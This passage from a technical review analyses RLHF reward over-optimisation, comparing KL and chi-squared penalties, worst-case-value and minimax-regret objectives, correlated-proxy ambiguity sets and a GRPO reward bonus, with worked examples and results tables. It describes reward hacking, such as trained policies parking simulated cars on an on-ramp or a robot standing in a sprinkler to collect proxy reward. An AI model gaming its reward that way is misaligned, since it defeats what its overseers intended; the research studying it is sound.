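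Andam, Bentahar and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about controllers that receive corrupted sensor readings. They show that using a fixed penalty weight amounts to solving a constrained problem with the Lagrange multiplier set in advance. To keep worst-case performance above a chosen level, their method raises the weight during training whenever performance falls short and lowers it otherwise. Their adversary changes the policy's inputs, not its rewards, so their experiments provide little evidence about RLHF, but the same distinction between a fixed penalty weight and a constraint applies.

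Finally, the equivalence guarantees a minimum value but does not bound regret. At $\beta=0.2$ the KL policy earns at least 0.443 under every reward in the set. The set includes the proxy itself, and if the proxy is right, the policy earns 0.56 while always giving C would earn 1. Regret over the whole set has no upper bound, because the set limits how far rewards can be cut below the proxy but not how far they can be raised above it. For example, the set includes a reward that makes C worth 1,000, and because the policy gives C only 16% of the time, its regret under that reward is about 840. Capping rewards at 1 excludes such cases, but the policy's regret under the proxy is still 0.44.

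## The case for optimising against the worst plausible reward

If every penalty implies an ambiguity set, one could instead choose the set directly so that it contains the rewards consistent with the data, then train the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. The main argument for this approach is a regret bound with a three-line proof. The bound assumes that the true reward is in the set and that training finds the policy with the highest worst-case value. Both assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

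### A bound without the trained policy's error

Let $V(\pi)=\min_{u\in\mathcal U}J_u(\pi)$ be a policy's worst-case value, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises it. If the true reward is in $\mathcal U$, then for any comparator $\pi_c$

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi_c).$$

The first inequality holds because the true reward is one of those the minimum runs over, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises $V$. Subtracting from the comparator's true value gives

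$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_c)-V(\pi_c).$$

So regret is at most the amount by which a reward in the set can understate the comparator's value, however badly the proxy misjudges the trained policy.

By contrast, the earlier bound for the chi-squared penalty includes a term for how much the proxy overvalues the trained policy, and its proof works only because the penalty grows faster than that error.

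In the running example, suppose the set contains only the two candidate rewards, with C worth 0 or 1. The value-robust policy always gives A, which earns 0.5 under both rewards. Because A's value is the same under both, the bound on regret against "always A" is zero. If C is good, the bound against "always C" is 1, while the actual regret is 0.5.

The guarantee disappears if the true reward is outside the set. For any member $u$ of the set, the same steps give

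$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_c)-V(\pi_c)+\big[J_u(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big],$$

and the bracket is once again a reward error on the trained policy, which nothing controls. Suppose someone wrongly decides that C must be worth at least 0.6. The value-robust policy now always gives C, with a supposed guarantee of 0.6. If C is worthless, it earns nothing and its regret against "always A" is 0.5, although the bound for rewards inside the set would be zero.

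A variant of the objective scores each policy by its worst-case improvement over the reference policy, $J_u(\pi)-J_u(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, across the set of plausible rewards. Taking the difference cancels the additive constants that preference data cannot determine. The reference policy scores zero under every reward in the set, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true reward is in the set, training therefore cannot leave the model worse than it started.

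### A ball around the proxy

In the ball that Wang and colleagues use for their algorithm, the adversary may change the rewards for a prompt by a total of at most $\delta$, adding up the absolute changes (an $\ell_1$ ball). To hurt a given policy most, the adversary spends the whole budget on its most common response, so the worst-case value is

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\delta\,\max_y\pi(y).$$

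A radius of 1 is just enough to include a worthless C. The worst-case value is then 0 for "always C" and $-0.5$ for "always A". The best policy gives A and C half the time each, with a worst-case value of $0.75-0.5=0.25$. Its regret is 0.25 whether C is worthless or good. None of the KL and chi-squared policies in the earlier tables keeps regret that low in both cases.

That result looks better than it is, because under this set the value-robust policy always splits its probability equally among the responses with the highest proxy rewards. Below a radius of 0.5 it puts all its probability on C, between 0.5 and 1.5 it splits it equally between A and C, and above 1.5 it splits it equally among all three. The proxy rewards determine which responses are included but don't affect their shares. If A's proxy reward were 0.1 instead of 0.5, A would still get half.

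The ball is also unweighted, like the one Derman and colleagues used, so the adversary can cut A's reward by 1, just as it can C's, even though the data on A is far better. The regret bound against "always A" is therefore 1, four times the actual regret.

If C is worthless, the half-and-half policy earns 0.25, less than the reference policy's 0.30. Scoring policies by their improvement over the reference policy would prevent this, but with this ball no policy could guarantee a gain, because a total change of 1 is enough to make all three responses worth 0.5, and then no policy beats the reference policy. Wang and colleagues minimise worst-case regret instead because of this pessimism. Another option is to choose a set of plausible rewards that takes the reference policy into account.

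### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that people trust a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they have seen. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. But a policy trained on average speed learned to park its cars on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but stopped the cars behind them from ever arriving.

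They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ (written $r$ in their notation) with the true reward under the reference policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount in states the reference policy seldom visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy's.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this definition into an ambiguity set. Let $p$ be the proxy reward, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Their set contains every reward $u$ with

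$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u]=0,\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u\,p]=\rho.$$

Fixing the reward's mean and variance loses no generality, because shifting or rescaling it doesn't change which policy is best. It also makes a policy's value equal to its improvement over the reference policy.

The adversary wants to minimise the trained policy's average reward, but all three constraints are averages under the reference policy. A change of measure puts everything on the same footing. With $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as before,

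$$\mathbb E_\pi[u]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z\,u]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(z-1)\,u].$$

Now split $z-1$ into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder $h$ that is uncorrelated with it, $z-1=g\,p+h$. The coefficient $g$ is the policy's average normalised proxy reward, $\mathbb E_\pi[p]$, and the variance of $h$ is $2D_{\chi^2}-g^2$. (The 2 comes from the factor of one half in the definition of $D_{\chi^2}$ used here.) The adversary's reward splits the same way, into $\rho\,p$ plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times some $e$ that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $p$. Only $e$ is free, and the adversary does best to point it directly against $h$:

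$$u_{\text{worst}}=\rho\,p-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\frac{z-1-g\,p}{\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}-g^2}}.$$

So the adversary cuts the reward of responses whose probability has risen by more than their proxy reward accounts for. Liu and colleagues reach the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Substituting it back leaves an ordinary maximisation with no adversary in it:

$$\max_\pi\;\;\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-g^2}.$$

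If the true reward has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy, its improvement over the reference policy is at least this quantity times $\sigma_{r^*}$, the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The same bound holds at higher correlations for any policy that raises the proxy reward.

The general proof gives a regret bound too. Over the whole set, a comparator's value ranges between $\rho g_c$ plus and minus the square-root term, so

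$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\,\sigma_{r^*}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{2D_c-g_c^2},$$

where $D_c$ and $g_c$ are the comparator's values of $D_{\chi^2}$ and $g$. This is a single-policy guarantee of the kind that the KL penalty lacks. In the running example the correlation is 0.92 if C is worthless. The bound is then 0.06 against "always A" and a useless 1.8 against "always C".

### How far the policy moves

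Because of the square root, moving twice as far from the reference policy in the same direction doubles both terms of the objective. If a direction is worth taking, the policy should therefore follow it until some response's probability reaches zero. A chi-squared penalty would stop the policy earlier, because the divergence itself quadruples when the distance doubles.

In the example, the best direction is to change each response's probability in proportion to its normalised proxy reward, until B's probability reaches zero. The resulting policy chooses A 96.8% of the time and C 3.2% of the time, for every correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 0.98. Above 0.98, the policy becomes "always C". Setting $\rho$ to 0.99 when C is worthless leaves the true reward outside the set and results in a regret of 0.5.

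| Objective | A | B | C | Regret if C is worth 0 | Regret if C is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the two candidate rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Worst reward in the ball of radius 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst reward with correlation 0.92 | 0.968 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty at 0.92 | 0.938 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

With three responses, fixing the correlation at 0.92 leaves only two possible rewards, up to shifts and rescaling. C is worthless under one and worth about 2.3 under the other, on a scale where A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0. The policy's 3.2% is a hedge between these two rewards.

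With many prompts, the correlation pools them all, so it depends on how the average reward varies between prompts, which can't be learned from preference data. Neither paper discusses this flaw. Subtracting from each reward the reference policy's average for that prompt fixes it. Raising each response's probability in proportion to its centred proxy reward then increases the true reward by an amount proportional to the covariance between the two rewards, so any positive correlation guarantees some improvement.

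Without centring, even that can fail. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards but their bound is not positive for any policy. In these problems, much of the proxy's variation comes from differences between starting states, which the policy cannot choose.

### The occupancy penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues derived their own objective from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, without an adversary. In the notation above, they prove that

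$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{r^*}}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

and train the policy that maximises the right-hand side. The two bounds are easy to compare as angles. Let $\cos\varphi=\rho$, and let $\cos\theta=g/\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$, which is the correlation between the proxy reward and the policy's changes in probability. In units of $\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$, Liu and colleagues' bound is $\cos(\theta+\varphi)$ and Laidlaw and colleagues' is $(\cos\theta-\sin\varphi)/\cos\varphi$. Both are positive exactly when $\theta+\varphi$ is below 90 degrees, so they prove improvement for the same policies. The worst-case bound is never the smaller of the two. For the policy with 3.2% on C, it guarantees an improvement of 0.18 if C is worthless, which is exactly the true figure, while the older bound guarantees 0.13.

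For tasks with many steps, both methods measure divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that it spends in each state taking each action. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, this is the same as comparing response probabilities. Over many steps, the difference matters a lot because small changes in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues give a counterexample in which the reference policy leaves a good state with some tiny probability at each step. Doubling that probability barely changes the action probabilities, but the new policy spends much more time in the bad state that follows. They prove that no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

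They tested KL and chi-squared penalties on five tasks where optimising the proxy alone does great harm. The first was the traffic simulator. The second was choosing lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, where the proxy leaves out political cost. The third was dosing insulin for a simulated diabetic patient, where the proxy counts the cost of treatment, not health. The fourth was a gridworld where a robot is meant to water tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler instead. The fifth was RLHF, with a larger reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with standard deviations for the two penalties. In every task except RLHF, both penalties are on occupancy.

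| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −1.15 ± 0.05 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −11.17 ± 0.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | −47.6 ± 0.6 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 ± 0.17 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Chi-squared beats KL every time, but the gap is large only in the tomato result, and the RLHF difference is well within the spread between seeds. The ranking also depends on what the penalty covers. When it covers only the states a policy visits, not its actions, KL has the better median on the pandemic task and on traffic, though its traffic results vary wildly. Penalising occupancy instead of action probabilities made more difference than changing the divergence. On the glucose task, the policy trained with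 a chi-squared penalty on actions scored −74.8, slightly below the reference policy.

For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, a choice nobody could make in practice. The comparison therefore shows what each penalty can achieve when perfectly tuned. They also found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients.

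### Max-min training on the control tasks

Liu and colleagues trained policies with their max-min objective on the same four control tasks and a language-model task. Their main baseline is Laidlaw and colleagues' ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation) algorithm.

Both methods need the density ratio $z$ for every state and action. Nobody can calculate this directly in a large simulator, so both estimate it with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the trained policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues noticed that the discriminator in the original ORPO code was barely learning. On the traffic task, its loss stayed near 1.4, the value for random guessing. They gave their own discriminator many more updates and added a second baseline, ORPO with the same longer discriminator training.

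They chose $\rho$ separately for each task, mainly by worst-case score: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for tomatoes. True rewards below are in each task's own units. Worst-case returns are in standard deviations, and the reference policy scores 0 by construction.

| Task | True: reference | True: ORPO | True: ORPO, longer | True: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO, longer | Worst case: max-min |
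|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |

On true reward, max-min training beats the reference policy on all four tasks. It beats the original ORPO on the pandemic and glucose tasks but loses to it on traffic and tomatoes. Compared with ORPO using the better discriminator, it is ahead on traffic and tomatoes and about equal on pandemic and glucose. So on the pandemic and glucose tasks, better density ratios account for nearly all of the gain over the original ORPO.

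The worst-case columns look far more impressive, but Liu and colleagues compute them over the same set, with the same $\rho$, that max-min training optimises against, so the method should do well on them. More surprisingly, every max-min score is negative, while the reference policy scores 0. On traffic, glucose and the pandemic, training started from the reference policy, so by these measurements it lowered the quantity it was supposed to raise. The theorem only limits how much worse than the reference policy the final policies can be, and that limit is large. The final policies did improve in true reward, but the guarantee doesn't explain the improvement.

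The density ratios are probably a large part of the problem. For ORPO on the pandemic task, a worst-case return of −5.3 million implies an average ratio of over 50 trillion. Liu and colleagues estimated that return from 20 simulated runs, so it mostly reflects how a neural network extrapolates. In their theory, even if the true ratio is bounded, the error bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Training the discriminator properly also raised the running time on the glucose task from about 7 hours to 37.

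Situations that the reference policy never reaches are even worse, because the adversary can set the reward there arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues exclude these situations from the worst-case score and count how often each policy enters them. On the tomato task, ORPO with longer training has the better worst-case score, but max-min enters unknown situations about a third as often. For max-min to come out ahead overall, the reward in those situations would have to be more than 13,000 standard deviations below average, which seems implausible for this task. On the glucose and pandemic tasks, the discriminator detected no such situations, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it missed them.

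The results at low values of $\rho$ also suggest that training isn't solving the stated problem. Training with a low $\rho$ relies least on the proxy, so it should be the safest. But at $\rho=0.1$, max-min training ended well below the reference policy on all four tasks. On glucose, for example, it scored −169 thousand, against −80 thousand for the reference policy. In theory, this can't happen if the true correlation is at least 0.1 and training finds the best policy.

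Another test scores the same trained policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations, including ones they were not trained for. On the traffic and pandemic tasks, the max-min policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less than ORPO's over most of the range. This is better evidence of robustness than the worst-case scores because the test rewards do not come from the adversary the max-min policies were trained against.

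### Narrowing the set with known features

Liu and colleagues also tried a smaller set of rewards, limited to weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights. For traffic, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can then change only the weights, and people can see which weights it chose. This version reached a true reward of −9.90 on the pandemic task, clearly better than every other method compared, and came close to ORPO on traffic, at −675.

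It also achieved positive worst-case scores over its own set, 0.20 on traffic and 0.65 on the pandemic. These are the only cases in which the trained policy provably beats the reference policy over a whole set of rewards, assuming the estimates are accurate. But neither set contains the true reward, which depends on commute time for traffic and includes political cost for the pandemic. The proxies lack these features. When Liu and colleagues added them to the test, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The smaller set made the worst case easier to guard against because it left out the kind of error that the proxy actually had.

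## The case for minimising worst-case regret

A value-robust policy can be safe and still miss most of the available reward. With the two candidate rewards, it always gives A and falls 0.5 short of the best policy if C is good. Giving A and C half the time each limits regret to 0.25 under either reward, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve here.

Wang and colleagues want RLHF to choose policies in this second way, which they call distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO). Ordinary distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) maximises worst-case value, so it penalises a policy for a reward under which every policy does badly, whereas DRRO counts only what a better choice could have gained under that reward.

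### Minimax regret before language models

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 in response to the conservatism of Abraham Wald's worst-case rule, as Kurtz and van Parys recount in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026). *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that Savage did not endorse the rule, and applies it to a problem close to RLHF, where the reward is known only to lie in some feasible set. The rule picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. If that regret is $R$, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than $R$ under any reward in the set. The same bound therefore holds against every comparator, whereas the value-robust bound is different for each. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same criterion for a finite list of environments that may differ in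 their dynamics as well as their rewards.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of why subtracting a benchmark can help. A learner has to guess the mean of a number that is either always 0.1 or equally likely to be 0 or 1. It may guess only 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. The worst-case loss is 0.29 for the first guess and 0.26 for the second, so DRO picks 0.6. But when the number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, 0.25 of the loss is noise that no guess can remove. Measured against the better of the two guesses in each case, the worst-case regret is 0.03 for guessing 0.3 and 0.21 for guessing 0.6, so minimising it picks 0.3.

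Minimax regret has also been used in AI safety. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a policy that always runs there scores well on average. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, training that only approximately maximises average reward can produce this policy. But a policy within $\epsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret loses at most $\epsilon$ to the best policy under any distribution of mazes. Maximising worst-case value doesn't give the same protection, because the adversary can choose mazes where even the best policy earns little. In their experiments, regret-based training generalised correctly more often than ordinary training, though not always. However, the theory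 assumes a reliable true reward in the unusual mazes, and RLHF has no such signal for unusual responses.

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, make the economic case with a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.10 and sells them at 2. Demand is roughly normal, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. A newsvendor who trusts the data orders about 117 papers, while one who uses DRO orders about 112. The larger order earns more under most of the normal distributions in the ambiguity set, and its advantage there is much bigger than its disadvantage under the others.

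The benchmark can also mislead. Agarwal and Zhang describe a choice between one model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions and another with losses of $0.5+\epsilon$ and 0.4. The second looks clearly better. But adding a third model, with losses of 0 and 1, reduces the lowest available loss on the first distribution to 0. The worst-case regrets of the first two models become 0.5 and $0.5+\epsilon$, so minimax regret picks the first. Without the third model, which neither rule would choose, minimax regret picks the second. The rule's preference between two options can thus depend on an option that it rejects, and a language model has an enormous number of such options.

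### From a Wasserstein ball to a single response

Worst-case regret is usually hard to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that merely evaluating it is NP-hard for some simple piecewise-linear losses, even though the corresponding worst-case value is tractable. The RLHF problem is much easier because expected reward is linear in the rewards and, at least in theory, a policy can treat each prompt separately.

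Wang and colleagues start with a distribution over reward functions that puts all its probability on the proxy. For each prompt, their ambiguity set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of this one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Higher-order versions average a power of the distance and then take the root. Here, the distance between two reward functions is the $\ell_p$ norm of the difference between their rewards for the prompt.

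Only the mean reward matters, so the set of reward distributions can be replaced by the set of their means. By Jensen's inequality, moving the distribution by $\delta$ on average moves its mean by at most $\delta$. Conversely, adding the same vector of length $\delta$ to every reward function moves both the distribution and its mean by exactly $\delta$. The possible means are therefore all the reward vectors within $\delta$ of the proxy's, whatever the order of the Wasserstein distance.

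The limit on the adversary applies to each prompt separately. If the policy can also choose its response probabilities separately for each prompt, the problem splits into one problem per prompt. A real language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so Wang and colleagues treat the split as an approximation.

For one prompt, let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$ and $\hat r_i$ its proxy reward. The adversary chooses changes $\Delta$ to the rewards, and the comparator is then the best policy under the changed rewards. For any given comparator $\pi'$, Hölder's inequality says that the changes can widen its lead by at most $\delta\|\pi'-\pi\|_{p^*}$, where $1/p+1/p^*=1$. The resulting gap is convex in $\pi'$, so it is largest for a comparator that always gives some single response $i$. For $p=1$, the norm is then the largest difference in any response's probability, which is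 $1-\pi_i$, and

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\delta}\text{regret}=\max_i\big\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big\}-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r].$$

The adversary can achieve this by using the whole budget to raise the reward of one response, the one with the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$. This response scores well under the proxy, but the policy gives it too rarely. In the value-robust problem over the same ball, the adversary instead cuts the reward of the most common response. So DRO guards against the proxy overrating the policy's most common response, while DRRO also guards against the proxy underrating a response the policy rarely gives.

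### The water-filling rule

To minimise worst-case regret, the policy has to keep every $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ below some level $t$. Each response with a proxy reward above $t$ therefore needs a probability of at least $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$. Any probability left over should go to the response with the highest proxy reward, so the best policy is

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max\{0,\;\hat r_i-t\}}{\delta}\;\text{ for all but the top response},\qquad \pi_{\text{top}}=1-\sum_{i\neq\text{top}}\pi_i.$$

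The level $t$ is the lowest that satisfies two conditions. First, the amounts by which rewards exceed $t$ must add up to at most $\delta$, or the required probabilities would add up to more than 1. Second, for the responses above $t$, the gaps between their rewards and the top reward must also add up to at most $\delta$, or the extra hedging would not be worthwhile. Lowering $t$ slightly lowers the adversary's best option by the same amount, but it also moves probability from the top response to each of the others above $t$, which reduces expected proxy reward in proportion to those gaps. Wang and colleagues call the rule water-filling because responses enter the policy one by one as the level moves past their rewards.

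In the running example with a radius of 1, the level is 0.25. C exceeds it by 0.75 and A by 0.25, which uses up the budget exactly. The only gap is 0.5. The policy therefore gives C 75% of the time, A 25%, and never B. Its worst-case regret is $1+0.25-0.875=0.375$. The value-robust policy over the same ball gives A and C half the time each, with a worst-case regret of 0.75. The table compares the two objectives at three radii.

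| Radius | Objective | A | B | C | Worst-case regret | Regret if C is worth 0 | Regret if C is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Regret-robust | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | Value-robust | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Regret-robust | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | Value-robust | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Regret-robust | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
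| 3 | Value-robust | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The regret-robust policy uses the sizes of the proxy rewards, and it changes smoothly with the radius. The value-robust policy jumps from one equal split to the next. (At a radius of 0.75, the set excludes a worthless C, which is why regret there can exceed the worst case.)

If C is worthless, however, the regret-robust policy is never better than the value-robust one, at any radius, and it always earns less than the reference policy because A's share never rises above a third. Its worst-case regret over the ball is lower because the ball is symmetric and so includes a world where C is worth 2, in which the half-and-half policy has its regret of 0.75. Over the two rewards that are in doubt, the half-and-half policy has the lower worst-case regret, 0.25 against 0.375.

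### Whether regret is too optimistic

Kurtz and van Parys object that minimax regret gives the best case as much weight as the worst. In their example, a planner must place a hub to keep the average squared distance to customers small, without knowing exactly where the customers will be. The regret of a location is its squared distance from the customers' true average position, so the regret-optimal hub is at the centre of all the possible averages. If customers could be anywhere, that centre is where the planner would have built by trusting the forecast, so minimising regret adds no protection. In one case where the area is bounded, the regret-optimal hub does worse than the forecast-based one at every radius, both when the forecast is right and in the worst case.

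Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the right direction to hedge depends on the payoffs. When newspapers are cheap to buy and sell at a high price, running out is the larger risk, so more uncertainty can justify a larger order. When margins are poor, minimising worst-case regret leads to a more cautious order. They also show that the method often makes little or no difference. If the loss is smooth and the best decision is unique, the regret-optimal decision stays close to the non-robust one when the uncertainty radius is small. For strictly convex quadratic losses, the two can coincide at every radius.

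Their reply holds when the upside is as credible as the downside, but there is reason to doubt that in RLHF. Centring the ball on the proxy implies that the top response is equally likely to be overrated or underrated, but training tends to find responses that the proxy overrates.

The problem gets worse as the proxy's error grows. If the proxy scores C at 5 instead of 1, and C is still worthless, the radius has to be 5 to include the true reward. The level is again 0.25, and the regret-robust policy gives C 95% of the time, for a regret of 0.475. The value-robust policy still splits equally between A and C and has a regret of 0.25. In general, both policies put all their probability on the top response until the radius exceeds that response's lead over the second. Beyond that point, only DRRO continues to favour the top response in proportion to its lead.

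### A reward bonus inside GRPO

Wang and colleagues build their algorithm on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Responses that score above the group's average become more likely, and the others less likely. DRRO leaves this procedure as it is and changes only the rewards. Up to a constant, minimising worst-case regret means maximising

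$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\max_i\{\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\}.$$

The gradient of this objective is the ordinary one with a bonus of $\delta$ added to the reward of whichever response attains the maximum. In the running example with a radius of 1, $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ starts at $-0.10$ for A, $-0.39$ for B and 0.99 for C, so C gets the bonus and its reward in training rises to 2. A KL penalty, written as a change to the reward, instead lowers C's reward once C becomes more common than under the reference policy. The DRRO bonus looks more like the exploration bonuses used in online training, but without the new labels needed to check whether the bonus was justified.

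Nobody can search all possible responses for the maximum, so Wang and colleagues replace it with the soft maximum

$$\tau\log\sum_i e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}.$$

The soft maximum spreads the bonus over many responses, with larger shares for those closer to the maximum. Its error is at most $\tau\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. That bound is very loose for text. The experiments allow 128 tokens per response and use $\tau=2$. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, $\log n$ is about 1,500, so the bound is about 3,000, while the proxy reward had risen by about 2.5 at the best point in training. Nonsense strings outnumber sensible ones so heavily that they would dominate an exact soft maximum unless the reward model scored them thousands of points lower.

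In practice, the algorithm sees only the 16 responses in each group. It estimates each response's share of the bonus by importance sampling, which gives more weight to responses that the model was unlikely to produce. Whole-response probabilities are tiny, so the algorithm first rescales them to add up to 1 within the group. Let $p_k$ be the rescaled probability of response $k$, $G$ the group size, and $\delta$ now a correspondingly rescaled radius. The formula for the bonus then simplifies to

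$$\text{bonus}_k=\frac{\delta\,G\,e_k}{\sum_l e_l/p_l},\qquad e_k=e^{(\hat r_k-\delta p_k)/\tau}.$$

The sum in the denominator becomes very large if any response in the group is much rarer than the others. With 16 equally likely responses, equal proxy rewards and Wang and colleagues' fixed setting of $\delta=40$, each bonus is 2.5. If one response is a thousand times less likely than the rest, every bonus falls below 0.05. The probabilities of hundred-token responses often differ by far larger factors, so the formula as written would often leave almost no bonus. Averaging the log probabilities over tokens would prevent this, but the paper does not describe doing so, and it is therefore unclear how closely the trained models follow the theory. A simpler version avoids the problem by giving the whole bonus to the sampled response with the largest $\hat r_k-\delta p_k$.

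The $\ell_1$ norm is also a practical choice. The bonus for a response depends only on that response's own probability when $p=1$ or $p=\infty$, but not for any other $p$, and the $p=\infty$ case is equivalent to $p=1$ with twice the radius. Computing the bonus under any other norm would require the probabilities of all the responses outside the group.

The radius can also grow during training, on the grounds that the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Wang and colleagues set the radius to a base value plus $\alpha$ times the measured KL divergence. They justify this by applying the inequality behind the KL penalty's guarantee to the absolute error $|\hat r-r^*|$ and treating its exponential-moment term as a constant. But that term can be large, and is infinite for heavy-tailed errors. The inequality also bounds only the average error over the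 policy's responses, while the radius has to cover the total error over all possible responses. The inequality therefore supports growing the radius, but doesn't show that the chosen radius is large enough to include the true reward.

None of their runs includes a KL penalty in the training loss. The algorithm measures the divergence only to set the radius and does not differentiate through it, so training does not directly penalise the policy for moving further from the reference policy. In the exact solution, a larger radius pushes the policy towards giving all possible responses equally often, which for a language model would in the limit mean random text. A stronger KL penalty instead pushes the policy towards the reference policy.

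Wang and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy. But the KL penalty differs less from DRRO than they suggest, since it is also equivalent to a worst-case change in the reward. DRRO doesn't improve the proxy either, because its bonus uses only the proxy's scores and the policy's probabilities.

### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

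Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO's policy earns at least as much true reward as DRO's at the same radius, provided that the proxy ranks all responses to a prompt correctly. DRO splits probability equally among the top $m$ responses, while DRRO gives decreasing shares to the top $k$, where $k$ is never larger than $m$. For every $j$, the top $j$ responses therefore get at least as much probability from DRRO as from DRO. Shifting probability up a correct ranking cannot lower the true reward.

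If the ranking is right, always giving the top response is optimal, and a robust objective can only make things worse. When C is worth 1, maximising the proxy earns 1, DRRO with a radius of 1 earns 0.875, and DRO earns 0.75. The theorem therefore means that DRRO does less harm than DRO where robustness isn't needed.

The same shift towards highly ranked responses hurts when the ranking is wrong at the top. When C is worthless, DRRO earns 0.125 and DRO earns 0.25. Over-optimisation is this kind of failure, since the true reward can fall only if training prefers some responses to better ones. The theorem would be more relevant if the proxy ranked most responses correctly and made mistakes only in the middle, but the theorem does not cover that case.

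### Relative and absolute coverage

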